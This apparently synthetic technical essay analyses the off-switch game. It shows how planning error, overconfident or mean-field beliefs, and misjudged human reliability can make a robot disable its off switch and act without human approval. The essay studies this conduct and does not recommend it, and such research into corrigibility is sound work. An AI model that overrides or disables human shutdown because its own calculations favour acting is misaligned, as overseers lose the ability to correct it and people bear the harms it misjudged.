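# Whether off-switch deference survives approximate planning

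## The off-switch game and the calculation its theorem takes for granted

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a robot and a human who may want to turn it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence published in 2017. The robot's job is to serve the human, but it does not know exactly what the human wants. According to the main theorem, if the human judges well, the robot does best by its own standards to leave the switch working and let the human decide.

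The result answers an older worry about machines that maximise a fixed objective. Such a machine will usually score worse on that objective if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody built in a survival instinct. An earlier proposal by Nate Soares and co-authors adjusted the machine's objective to remove this reason. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such adjustments can at best make the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off. Under the off-switch game's assumptions, the machine strictly prefers to leave the human in charge.

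The robot chooses to defer by comparing expected values, and the proof assumes that it calculates those values correctly. Real AI systems estimate them by sampling, by searching to a limited depth, or with a trained network. Even if the theorem is true, we may be able to conclude little from it about such systems.

### The game

There is one round and one act under consideration. The act's value to the human is a number U, which the human knows. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, its *belief*, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot moves first and has three options:

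- It can *override*, written a: it performs the act without leaving the human a choice, for instance by disabling the switch.
- It can *defer*, written w(a): it proposes the act and waits. The human then either approves, and the robot goes ahead, or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, written s.

Human and robot receive the same payoff, since the robot's goal is the human's utility.

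| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would switch it off | Payoff if the human would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Defer, w(a) | 0 | U |
| Override, a | U | U |
| Switch itself off, s | 0 | 0 |

The human's reply matters only in the first row. Asking permission also doesn't change the value of an act that the human approves.

Write π(U) for the probability that the human approves an act worth U. Overriding then has expected value μ, switching off has value 0, and deferring has expected value E[π(U)·U]. The *deference margin* is the gap between deferring and the better of the other two:

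Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(μ, 0)

A robot is *Bayes-optimal* if it picks the option with the highest expected value, computed exactly from a correctly updated belief. A Bayes-optimal robot defers whenever Δ is positive.

Deferring helps the robot only because π varies with U. If the human approved with some fixed probability p, whatever the act was worth, deferring would be worth pμ, which lies between 0 and μ and so can never exceed the larger of the two. The switch is useful when a human presses it because the act is bad, since the press is then evidence about U that a switch tripped by lightning would not give.

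### The theorem and its proof

A rational human approves when U is zero or more and refuses otherwise. Deferring to such a human yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, in other words max(U, 0). The margin becomes

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

By the theorem, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the belief assigns nonzero probability to both U > 0 and U < 0.

For the first part, note that max(U, 0) is at least as large as U, and at least as large as 0, for every value U could take. Averages preserve these inequalities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0, and therefore at least the larger of them. For the second part, look at how much deferring gains over each rival. It beats overriding by the size of the harm whenever U is negative, and it beats switching off by the size of the benefit whenever U is positive. Hence

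Δ = min( E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)] )

The first term is the expected harm that the human's veto prevents, and the second is the expected benefit that the human's approval allows. If U has some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative, both terms are positive and deferring is the unique best move.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard theorem of decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The human's reply reveals the sign of U, which is all the robot needs to choose well between acting and stopping. The reasoning holds even when the robot is already very confident that the act is good. But the proof establishes only the sign of Δ, not a positive lower bound on its size, and Δ shrinks to zero as the robot's belief about U narrows towards a single value.

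### Two hotel bookings

An example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates the sizes involved. Rob, an AI assistant, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice without knowing how much she would like it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works the example with two uniform beliefs, meaning that each treats every value in its range as equally likely. Here Rob is the "unsure robot" under the first belief and the "confident robot" under the second.

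| | The unsure robot | The confident robot |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about U | uniform from −40 to 60 | uniform from −10 to 90 |
| Chance that Alice approves | 60% | 90% |
| Average U if she approves | 30 | 45 |
| Value of deferring | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |
| Value of booking at once | 10 | 40 |
| Deference margin Δ | 8 | 0.5 |

Both robots should ask first. The unsure robot gains a good deal by asking, since nearly half of the outcomes it considers possible are bad for Alice. The confident robot gains half a point on a booking worth 40, a little over one per cent.

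The formula with the minimum gives the same margins more directly. The unsure robot's veto term is 8, a 40% chance of avoiding an average loss of 20. The confident robot's veto term is 0.5, a 10% chance of avoiding an average loss of 5.

The confident robot is as uncertain as the other by the usual measure, since both beliefs are 100 points wide and have a standard deviation of about 28.9. The beliefs differ in how far they extend below zero. For a uniform belief 100 points wide that extends down to −L, with L no more than 50, the margin is L²/200. Cutting L from 40 to 10 therefore divides the margin by sixteen. Uncertainty about an act's value favors deference only if the belief includes values on both sides of zero.

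### A human who sometimes errs

A perfectly rational human is a strong assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool: it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To cover the ground between the toddler and the ideal judge, they use a *noisily rational* human, who approves better acts more often but sometimes gets it wrong:

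π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures the noise. At β = 0 the human makes no errors, and as β grows the reply approaches a coin toss. For a given β, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With β = 10, the human approves an act worth −10 about 27% of the time and an act worth −50 less than 1% of the time.

If the robot's belief is a normal distribution (a bell curve), the margin splits into two terms:

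Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which the chance of approval rises as the act gets better. The split follows from an identity for normal distributions, E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π′(U)]. Subtracting max(μ, 0) from the right-hand side gives the formula.

The first term is what the robot gains because the human's reply correlates with U. It grows with the variance of the belief and with the average slope. For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals E[π(1 − π)]/β, which is small when the human is very noisy or when the human's answer is nearly certain in advance.

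In the second term, a *correction* is a reply that reverses what the robot would have done without asking. It is a veto if μ is positive and an approval if μ is negative. The probability of a correction times |μ| is the expected loss from corrections if they were unrelated to U, as when lightning trips the switch. The robot should defer when the value of the evidence in the reply exceeds this loss.

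If the two hotel robots have normal beliefs with the same means and standard deviations as before, and the human is rational, the average slope is the height of the bell curve at U = 0. The formula then gives 10.8 − 3.6 = 7.2 for the unsure robot and 4.4 − 3.3 = 1.1 for the confident one. The uniform beliefs gave 8 and 0.5, so the shape of the tail alone can double a small margin.

Noise in the human's choices reduces both margins, and enough of it makes them negative. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that with a normal belief, Δ stays at or above zero exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). For the normal versions of the hotel robots, this allows β up to about 42 for the unsure robot and about 10 for the confident one. Above these limits, the robot books the room without asking even if its planning is Bayes-optimal.

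The game doesn't depend on the bell curve or this particular noise model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends it to arbitrary beliefs and any human policy that depends on U. In their analysis, whether the robot should defer depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the human's.

### What the robot has to compute

To act on the theorem, a robot needs four things:

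1. its belief about U, updated on whatever evidence it has;
2. how the human's reply depends on U, that is, the function π;
3. the expected value of each option, given the belief and π;
4. the comparison between those values.

In the hotel example, the first two steps require no computation because the example stipulates their results. The third takes one line of arithmetic, and the fourth is a subtraction. Outside such examples, each step can require a lot of computation.

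The off-switch game is the simplest in a family of models called *assistance games*. In these games, a human and a machine act in a shared environment, often over many steps, and both receive the same reward. Only the human knows the parameters of the reward function, so the machine has to infer them from what the human does. Researchers also call this idea cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and an earlier version is known as the hidden-goal Markov decision process.

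In these larger games, the first two items on the list depend on each other. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, the robot's belief update depends on the human's entire policy as well as the action it has just observed. An action is evidence about the objective only to the extent that the human would have acted differently under other objectives. The number of possible objectives is another obstacle. Most earlier experiments used around ten or fewer discrete possibilities, whereas the test environment of *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10^400, too many for any computer to sum over one at a time.

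*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's preference can change each round and both sides learn how to act. It gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which few theorists expect.

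This worst-case result is about finding good policies for both players together, so it does not show that one decision to defer is hard. Given a belief over a single number and a known π, that decision takes one integral. The difficulty lies in obtaining the belief and π, and in working out U when an act's value depends on many later choices. Still, the result rules out a general assumption that machines in assistance games plan exactly.

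Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so designers will probably have to build the system's beliefs and updating rules from heuristics and approximations. Neth likewise counts certainty of correct updating among the theorem's premises, along with expected-utility maximisation and perfect access to the human's preferences.

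### Planning error and other errors

The *planning error*, ε, is the largest gap between the value a planner assigns to an option and that option's exact expected value under the robot's belief. For example, the confident robot might have the right belief and the right model of Alice but calculate the value of deferring as 39 instead of 40.5. Booking, valued at 40, would then look better, and the robot would book without asking, a mistake that more computation would fix.

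More computation would not fix a wrong objective. In one of Carey's examples, a hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal odds. An act is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and the alternative is worth 1. Because of a sign error in its code, the robot values the act at 2 + 52θ, though it calculates correctly from that formula. It prefers the act whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the human could say about θ, including an order to shut down, changes its choice. When θ is 1, the human loses 50.

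A wrong model of the human is a different kind of error. A robot that assumes Alice never errs, when her β is really 10, has the wrong π, however carefully it computes with it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied such mistakes in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, using a related game where the human gives orders and the robot chooses whether to follow them. The robot obeyed less than it should have when its model left out features of the world that the human cared about, and it obeyed more when the model included irrelevant extra features.

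Errors from approximate updating also come from a shortage of computation, but the definition of ε takes the robot's belief as given, so they count as errors in the belief.

Even exact planning doesn't guarantee deference when each side has private information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that an AI playing optimally can then override even a rational human. In their file-deletion example, the best policies have the AI run some code without asking, and they yield an average utility of 7/4, compared with 1 for always waiting. This doesn't happen in the original game because the human there knows everything the robot knows.

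## How large an error must be to flip the decision

In the original game, a robot that calculates exactly defers whenever the deference margin Δ is positive. A robot that calculates approximately compares estimates, and the best option may not have the highest estimate. The amount of error it can tolerate follows from the definitions of Δ and ε alone, so the result holds for any belief and any model of the human.

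### Twice the planning error

Suppose the planner's value for each option lies within ε of the exact one. Deferring is really worth max(μ, 0) + Δ, so its estimate is at least max(μ, 0) + Δ − ε. Neither rival is really worth more than max(μ, 0), so neither rival's estimate exceeds max(μ, 0) + ε. The robot is therefore sure to defer if

Δ > 2ε

This condition cannot be weakened. Suppose μ is positive and Δ is less than 2ε. If the planner undervalues deferring by ε and overvalues overriding by ε, overriding appears better by 2ε − Δ, so the robot disables the switch. The confident hotel robot has a margin of 0.5 points between options worth about 40, so opposite errors of just over 0.25 points in the two estimates are enough to flip its decision.

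Planning error mainly threatens the human's control when the robot thinks the act is good. When μ is negative, the next-best option to deferring is switching off, so a small miscalculation can make the robot shut itself down. The human then loses a possible benefit but not control. To override the human, the robot would have to misjudge a larger gap, Δ + |μ|. With a rational human and a normal belief of standard deviation 1, overriding takes errors of about 1 if the mean is −2, but only about 0.004 if the mean is +2. Agrawal and colleagues prove that Δ is the same for a belief and its mirror image around zero, so Δ alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

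The same bound appears in the theory of reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from experience which actions bring reward. Researchers call the difference in value between the best and second-best actions the *action gap*. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand (2011) considers a machine that chooses between two actions after estimating the value of each to within ε. If it picks the worse action, the gap is at most 2ε. When deferring is the best move, Δ is the action gap of the off-switch game.

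*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a small error can lead to the worst possible policy. An agent can repeatedly eat cake, which brings an immediate reward and a 50% chance of ending up in a permanently bad state, or it can abstain. Abstaining is only slightly better, so an error as small as the difference can lead the agent to eat the cake every time, which is the worst policy. The paper proposes an updating rule that widens the gap between the two actions' values without changing which action is best. The rule works where an action can lead back to the state it started from, which never happens in a one-round game.

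The gap in value exists only because the robot chooses from a short list of separate options. If it could also choose how long to wait for an answer, two waits of almost the same length would usually have almost the same value. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026) study continuous choices like this in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*. Errors in such problems shift the chosen action along a scale, by an amount that depends on how steeply value falls away from the best action and how smoothly the error varies between neighbouring actions. An error might therefore make the robot cut its wait short by a little or a lot.

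### Policies that lose little

Guarantees for approximate planners often bound the control error of the whole policy, which is the expected value it loses compared with the best policy. Singh and Yee (1994) derive a well-known bound in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. If a machine's estimates of its actions' values are all within ε of the true values, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Small errors therefore can't cause arbitrarily bad performance. In a game with one round, γ is effectively zero, so the loss is at most 2ε.

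This is reassuring about the payoff, but it doesn't settle whether the robot defers. When μ is positive, a policy that always overrides has a control error of exactly Δ. So if a planner is guaranteed to have a control error of at most 0.01, the robot can override every time Δ is 0.01 or less and still meet the guarantee.

A low control error does limit how often the robot fails to defer when the margin is large. Each time the robot does anything other than defer, it gives up at least Δ. Its control error is therefore at least Δ times the probability that it doesn't defer, which rearranges to

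Pr(not deferring) ≤ control error / Δ

With a control error of 0.4, the unsure hotel robot (Δ = 8) fails to defer at most 5% of the time, and the confident one (Δ = 0.5) at most 80%. When Δ is no larger than the control error, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. A better proof wouldn't lower these limits, because a robot that chooses randomly between deferring and the best alternative, with suitable probabilities, reaches them exactly.

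Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses the same step for a different kind of agent, whose utility function includes a separate, heavily weighted term for deferring. Designers choose the margin for that agent, while in the plain game it depends on what the robot believes. Nayebi's bound also adds four times the error in the learned utility function to the control error. The argument doesn't seem to need this addition, because Nayebi measures control error by the true utility, which already counts any loss from learning the wrong one.

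*Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) bounds the probability that a policy learned from a fixed record of past decisions disagrees with the optimal one, provided the action gap is positive. The guarantee requires more data when the gap is smaller.

Averaging over many decisions can hide the problem. In one of Farahmand's examples, a random walk along a chain of 500 states, the policy's loss shrinks much faster than the error in its value estimates, so the policy becomes nearly optimal while the estimates are still well off. This happens because few states have small gaps. But those few states may be the ones where the robot decides whether to leave the switch alone.

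Suppose a robot faces many separate decisions whose margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and it overrides whenever the margin is below 0.45. It then overrides in 4.5% of decisions, but its control error averages only 0.01 per decision, which is 1/500 of the average margin. If better planning cuts the control error a hundredfold, the share of overrides that this error permits falls only tenfold, because lowering the cutoff reduces both the number of overrides and the average loss from each.

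### How fast the margin shrinks

For a normal belief and a rational human, the margin has a simple formula. Write φ for the height of the standard bell curve and Φ for the area under it to the left of a point. The value of deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

which the documentation of predtools, a statistics package, lists as the unit normal loss integral. Subtracting max(μ, 0) gives

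Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

With σ = 1 this is a function that people in logistics look up in tables, for instance in *Standard Distributions*, where its name is the unit loss function. Its values fall very quickly:

| Mean μ (σ = 1) | Chance of a veto | Margin Δ | Planning error that can flip the decision (Δ/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.0085 | 0.0042 |
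| 3 | 0.13% | 0.00038 | 0.00019 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.000007 | 0.0000036 |

For another σ, multiply every column except the chance of a veto by σ.

Each step down the table divides the margin by a larger number, about 5, then 10, 22 and 53. As μ grows, a veto prevents less harm on average and also becomes less likely, with its probability falling faster than exponentially, like the tail of a bell curve. The two values the robot compares also get larger. At μ = 4, overriding is worth 4 and deferring is worth 4.000007, so the robot needs each value correct to about one part in a million.

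Narrowing the belief has the same effect as raising the mean. With μ fixed at 1, cutting σ from 1 to 0.25 shrinks the margin from 0.083 to 0.0000018, a factor of about 47,000. More evidence usually narrows a belief, so margins tend to shrink as a robot learns, and it needs increasingly precise arithmetic to reach the same decision.

Rounding error alone can exceed the limit. In a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.002 apart. The two values at μ = 3 are 3 and 3.00038, so a computer using that format would store them as the same number.

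The last column of the table assumes the worst case, in which the two estimates are off in opposite directions. Errors in the same direction do much less damage. A robot that picks the highest estimate responds only to differences between estimates, a fact that *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses in a proof about learned rewards. An error common to all the options therefore does not change its choice. Deferring and overriding have a lot in common, because both lead to the act whenever the human approves.

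Suppose the planner overestimates the act's value by the same amount c in every case, but predicts the human's replies correctly. The estimate for overriding rises by c, and the estimate for deferring rises by c times the chance of approval, so the gap between them shrinks by only c times the chance of a veto. The robot overrides only if c is larger than Δ divided by the chance of a veto. This threshold equals the average harm that a veto prevents. With σ = 1, it is 0.80 at μ = 0 and still 0.23 at μ = 4. At μ = 4, a shared error of 0.2 therefore doesn't change the decision, although errors of four millionths in opposite directions on the two estimates can.

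So the 2ε bound may be far too pessimistic for some planners, but it's hard to count on this without knowing how the planner works. If a planner evaluates each option in a separate calculation, there is no particular reason to expect the same error in each.

### Whether a cheap mistake is harmless

One could argue that these errors matter little, because an error can flip the decision only if Δ is at most 2ε, and when μ is positive, the loss from overriding is exactly Δ. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the general pattern, in which a wrong choice becomes more likely but less harmful as the action gap shrinks. If the robot with μ = 4 and σ = 1 has the right belief, a rational human would veto about one such act in 32,000, and the average harm from a bad one would be 0.23. Acting without asking looks reasonable here, and the human's time spent answering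 might be worth more than the harm it prevents.

I think this argument is correct for a robot whose belief is right.

Δ is an expectation under the robot's belief, but the human bears the actual outcome. Suppose the evidence supports a standard deviation of 4 and the robot uses 1. The act then has a 16% chance of being harmful, and overriding loses 0.33 on average, about 47,000 times what the robot calculates. Overconfidence makes the mistake both likely and serious because it shrinks the margin the robot computes without reducing the actual harm.

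An exact planner would have avoided that harm. The theorem holds even if the robot's probabilities are badly miscalibrated, as long as the human is rational and the robot knows it. An overconfident robot that correctly compares 4.000007 with 4 still asks, and the human, who knows U, vetoes the bad acts. Small planning errors remove this protection, first in the cases where the robot is most confident.

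A smaller error can flip the decision when the human sometimes makes mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues prove a threshold under which an exact robot with μ = 4 and σ = 1 defers only if the human's noise β is at most 0.125. With the correct σ of 4, it would defer for β up to 2. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human sends the robot signals about their preferences. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, so machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty risk disabling their own off-switch.

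An off switch is also meant for cases where the robot is overconfident. Carey argues that a shutdown button is there in case all other assurances fail, and that nobody would need one if the designers had got the robot's prior and reward function exactly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an agent that is overconfident in its evaluations will be hard to correct, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference in their game as "hostage" to calibration.

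A defender of the argument that these mistakes lose little value could answer that a sensible robot allows for its own overconfidence. If the robot gives even a 1% chance to the wider belief, its margin rises from 0.000007 to about 0.0033, almost entirely because of that 1%. It can then tolerate errors of up to 0.0017, more than 450 times as large as before. Flips that still happen lose little value even by an estimate that accounts for overconfidence. But this answer only works for robots that make the allowance, because a robot that doesn't will calculate a tiny loss, which won't reveal the problem.

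Singh and Yee also warn that if a task's only aim is to reach a goal and the discount factor is low, a policy that never reaches the goal can score almost as well as the best one. They advise choosing payoffs so that policies meet the criteria that matter despite small numerical errors. The off-switch game has the same problem because its payoff counts the value of the act but gives no value to a working switch in itself. A robot can therefore remove the human's control completely while losing almost no payoff.

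### Exact ties

If the human is rational and the robot is certain that U is not negative, Δ is exactly zero. Deferring and overriding then have the same expected value, and the theorem permits either. If the robot is instead certain that U is not positive, deferring has the same expected value as switching off. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it weakly prefers to wait, and strictly corrigible if it strictly prefers to wait. By the weaker definition, a robot at a tie is corrigible even if it disables the switch every time.

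Even an uncertain robot can be indifferent between overriding and deferring if the human is noisily rational. With a normal belief, this happens exactly at |μ| = σ²/(2β). Wängberg and colleagues likewise find that, for any belief, the robot is indifferent when the two options have equal expected value. Near such a point, errors will make some robots override when they should defer and others defer when they should override.

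When options tie, the tolerable error is zero, so any error can decide the choice. The general theory offers little guidance on ties. Singh and Yee let the machine break them arbitrarily, and Farahmand does the same but requires it to be consistent. Arbitrary tie-breaking makes sense if only the payoff matters, since tied options are worth the same. In a program, the choice may depend on which option the programmer listed first.

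Designers could tell the robot to defer whenever deferring ties for the best option. In the game, this loses no value by the robot's own estimate, and it protects against errors in that estimate. A robot that is certain an act is worth 5, when it is really worth −50, would defer, and the human would veto the act.

Exact ties are fragile because a trivial gain or loss can break them. Carey examines designs that make a machine indifferent to shutdown by giving it, when it shuts down, the reward it would have expected otherwise. Such a machine leaves the button alone if avoiding it slightly reduces its expected reward, but avoids the button if doing so brings even a trivial gain, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else. Carey also considers having the machine defer when indifferent, but objects that it would then defer whenever a shutdown button was available, which defeats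 the point of giving it autonomy.

That objection is weaker in the off-switch game, where ties arise only for particular beliefs, but the tie-breaking rule is still fragile. A rounding error in the ninth decimal place, or a slight loss from waiting for the human's answer, is enough to turn a tie into a narrow preference for overriding, and the rule then no longer applies. To cover near-ties, designers would have to extend the rule to any difference within a set margin.

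## Errors in the robot's belief about the human

The 2ε bound takes the robot's belief as given, so it doesn't cover errors in that belief. A robot can calculate correctly from its belief and still disable the switch because approximate inference gave it the wrong belief. Unlike the robot with a sign error that Carey describes, this robot has the right model and would have deferred if it had used exact inference.

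Errors in the robot's belief about the human rarely matter to an exact planner when the human is perfectly rational. If the human sometimes errs, the robot must weigh its own uncertainty against the human's unreliability, and a mistake about either can change whether it defers.

### How much variance deference needs

By the threshold of Agrawal and colleagues, a robot with a normal belief should defer to a noisily rational human when

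|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

To see why, take a positive μ, so that the rival option is overriding. Deferring and overriding have different outcomes only if the human vetoes the act. Write v(U) for the chance of a veto, 1/(1 + exp(U/β)). Then

Δ = −E[U·v(U)] = −Pr(veto) · E[U | veto]

The robot should therefore ask only if a veto would convince it that the act is bad on average. If it would still favour the act after a veto, it expects to do better by preventing the veto.

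The next step is to rewrite the chance of a veto as

v(U) = exp(−U/2β) / (exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β))

The denominator is symmetric around zero. Multiplying a bell curve by the numerator gives a positive constant times another bell curve, with the same variance and mean μ − σ²/(2β). So Δ has the opposite sign to the average of U/(exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β)) under this shifted curve. Replacing U with −U only flips the sign of this expression, so its average has the same sign as the shifted mean and is zero when that mean is zero. Δ is therefore positive exactly when μ is below σ²/(2β). The case of negative μ, where the rival option is switching off, follows from the mirror symmetry of Δ.

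Suppose μ = 1 and β = 0.5, so that the robot needs a variance of at least 1 to defer. If the correct variance is 1.2, deferring is worth about 1.026 and overriding is worth 1, so the robot should defer. If approximate inference gives a variance of 0.9, the robot values deferring at about 0.987 and overrides. Its planning error ε is zero, because both values are exact for the belief it has. With the other two parameters correct, an estimated mean above 1.2 or an estimated β above 0.6 would also make the robot override.

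The unsure hotel robot can tolerate much more of this error than the confident one. If both have normal beliefs with variance 833, as before, and Alice's β is 10, the unsure robot needs a variance of only 200 to defer, so it defers even if it underestimates its variance by three quarters. The confident robot needs 800, so an underestimate of just over 4% makes it book without asking.

The direction of the error also matters, because a robot that overestimates its variance asks too often and wastes some of the human's time, while one that underestimates it asks too rarely.

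### Treating correlated unknowns as independent

*Variational inference*, a common method of approximation, tends to underestimate the robot's uncertainty. A robot with many unknowns has to track how each relates to all the others, which soon takes a lot of computation. Variational inference instead replaces the exact belief with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions. Often this family treats all the unknowns as independent, and the method is then called the *mean-field* approximation.

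Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, work out the effect on a normally distributed belief. The approximation gets every mean right. It never overestimates a variance, and it underestimates at least one if any of the unknowns are correlated. It gives each unknown the variance that would remain if the robot already knew all the others. For two unknowns with correlation ρ, that is the correct variance multiplied by 1 − ρ².

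Suppose the robot is unsure about both U and how much the human values comfort, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. The factor is then 0.75, which reduces a variance of 1.2 to 0.9. This is enough to make the robot in the example above override, as is any correlation above about 0.41. For the confident hotel robot with β = 10, a correlation just above 0.2 is enough.

More unknowns make the shrinkage worse. If every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, the shrinkage factor falls towards 1 − ρ as the number of unknowns grows, so with many unknowns a correlation of 0.17 is enough to reverse the result in the example. The usual measure of fit may not reveal this. Margossian and Saul prove that in this case the mismatch per unknown between the approximate and exact beliefs tends to zero, while every variance stays too small by the same fraction.

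A mean-field robot can overestimate the variance of U as well as underestimate it, because U may combine several unknowns. Suppose U is the sum of two unknowns with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. The approximation then gives half the correct variance, because it shrinks both variances and drops the correlation. If U is instead the difference between the two, say the pleasure of a hotel minus its cost, the approximation gives one and a half times the correct variance, and the robot asks too often. A designer can't predict which way the robot will err without knowing how the unknowns combine.

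The errors are even less predictable when the belief isn't normal. In Margossian and Saul's experiments with such beliefs, the method shrank variances on average but not in every case. Other definitions of the closest match give different errors. Margossian and Saul (2024) prove in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that, whichever definition is used, an approximation without dependencies can get at most one of three measures of uncertainty right if the exact belief contains them. One of these measures is the variances of the individual unknowns. But even if the robot got those right, it could still get the variance of U wrong when U is a sum. With a correlation of 0.5, it would have only two thirds of the correct variance, because it ignores that the two unknowns tend to be high or low together.

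### One guess in place of a distribution

An approximation that takes less computation replaces the robot's distribution over objectives with the most likely or average objective, and the robot plans as if that objective were certain. Such a robot can't learn anything about the objective from the human's reply.

Suppose the unsure hotel robot plans as if the room were worth exactly 10, its average estimate. If it also believes that Alice never errs, it expects her to approve, so asking and booking are both worth 10, and any loss from waiting makes booking the better choice. If it believes that Alice's β is 10, it expects her to approve with a probability of 73% and values deferring at 7.3, so it books and calculates that it has avoided a loss of 2.7. If it planned with its full uniform belief, it would value deferring to the same noisy Alice at about 16.5.

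Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state, as a corollary of their theorem, that if the robot's belief puts all its weight on a single objective, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. This is reasonable for a robot that knows the objective, because a veto could only be a mistake. But a best-guess planner behaves the same way without knowing the objective.

Drawing one objective at random from the belief and planning as if it were true has the same effect. This method, called Thompson sampling, is popular because repeated draws lead a machine to try different actions. In the off-switch game, each draw gives a definite value of U. If there is any cost of delay or any doubt about the human, the robot overrides after a positive draw and switches itself off after a negative one. The unsure robot would book 60% of the time and shut down 40% of the time, whatever the true value of U. That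 is worth 6 on average, compared with 10 for always booking and 18 for asking Alice, if she never errs. Even if the robot's belief is perfectly calibrated, its decision doesn't take into account how uncertain it is.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, examines these shortcuts in a model where the robot has to learn the human's preferences. The human first sends a message made up of choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot infers a utility function from these choices, then decides whether to adopt a new option, keep the existing one, or defer.

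In this model, a robot with no uncertainty has no reason to defer to a human whose choices are noisy. The paper also proves that if sending a message lowers the payoff, deferring is never optimal for such a robot, even when the human is fully rational. The paper's warning against models that ignore uncertainty applies to neural networks that return a single estimate. The proof would not apply to a network trained to return a distribution, though that distribution could still be too narrow.

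They also simulated 1,000 problems, each with 30 noisy choices, and compared four ways of computing the robot's belief. The robot that used only the single most probable utility function never deferred. The other three methods represented uncertainty, two with a normal approximation and one by sampling from the exact, skewed belief. All three led to similar proportions of each decision. The researchers take this as evidence that being approximately Bayesian is much better than ignoring uncertainty.

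That seems right as a comparison with the best-guess robot, but similar proportions don't show that the methods agreed case by case. A method that wrongly overrides in some problems and wrongly defers in as many others will still have the correct totals. Randomly generated problems may also include few near the threshold, where small differences between beliefs matter.

### How often the human's reply is wrong

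The robot also needs a belief about how reliable the human's reply is. Neth returns to the confident hotel robot and supposes that, with some small probability q, Alice's reply is the opposite of what she prefers. The channel may garble her words, or she may be lying to the robot or to herself. Once q is above about 1.2%, the robot expects to do better by booking without asking.

The figure follows from the robot's belief. There is a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel, by 45 points on average, and in that case she approves with probability 1 − q. There is a 10% chance that she would dislike it, by 5 points on average, and she then approves by mistake with probability q. Deferring is therefore worth

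0.9 × 45 × (1 − q) − 0.1 × 5 × q = 40.5 − 41q

Booking is worth 40, so the robot defers only if q is below 0.5/41, or 1.2%. For the unsure robot, deferring is worth 18 − 26q and booking is worth 10, so it defers only if q is below 8/26, or about 31%.

| Chance of a wrong reply, q | Confident robot: value of deferring (booking = 40) | Unsure robot: value of deferring (booking = 10) |
|---|---|---|
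| 0% | 40.5 | 18 |
| 1% | 40.09 | 17.74 |
| 2% | 39.68 | 17.48 |
| 10% | 36.4 | 15.4 |
| 31% | 27.79 | 9.94 |

If the correct value of q is 1% and the robot estimates 2%, the confident robot stops deferring. The unsure robot would stop deferring only if its estimate were wrong by about 30 percentage points.

One percentage point is a demanding standard. The robot would need about 10,000 replies to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 1.2% by two standard errors. It would also need to know what Alice really wanted each time, but it has to ask her because it can't observe that directly.

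The robot also needs to know how Alice's errors depend on the stakes. In Neth's example, she is as likely to give the wrong answer about a terrible hotel as about a mediocre one, whereas a noisily rational Alice makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. With the same uniform belief, the confident robot would defer to a noisily rational Alice as long as β is below about 6.6, at which point she gives the wrong answer nearly 8% of the time. So the robot can tolerate more than six times as many errors if she makes them mostly on unimportant choices. A robot that correctly estimated her error rate at 5%, but assumed that the errors were unrelated to the stakes, would wrongly override her.

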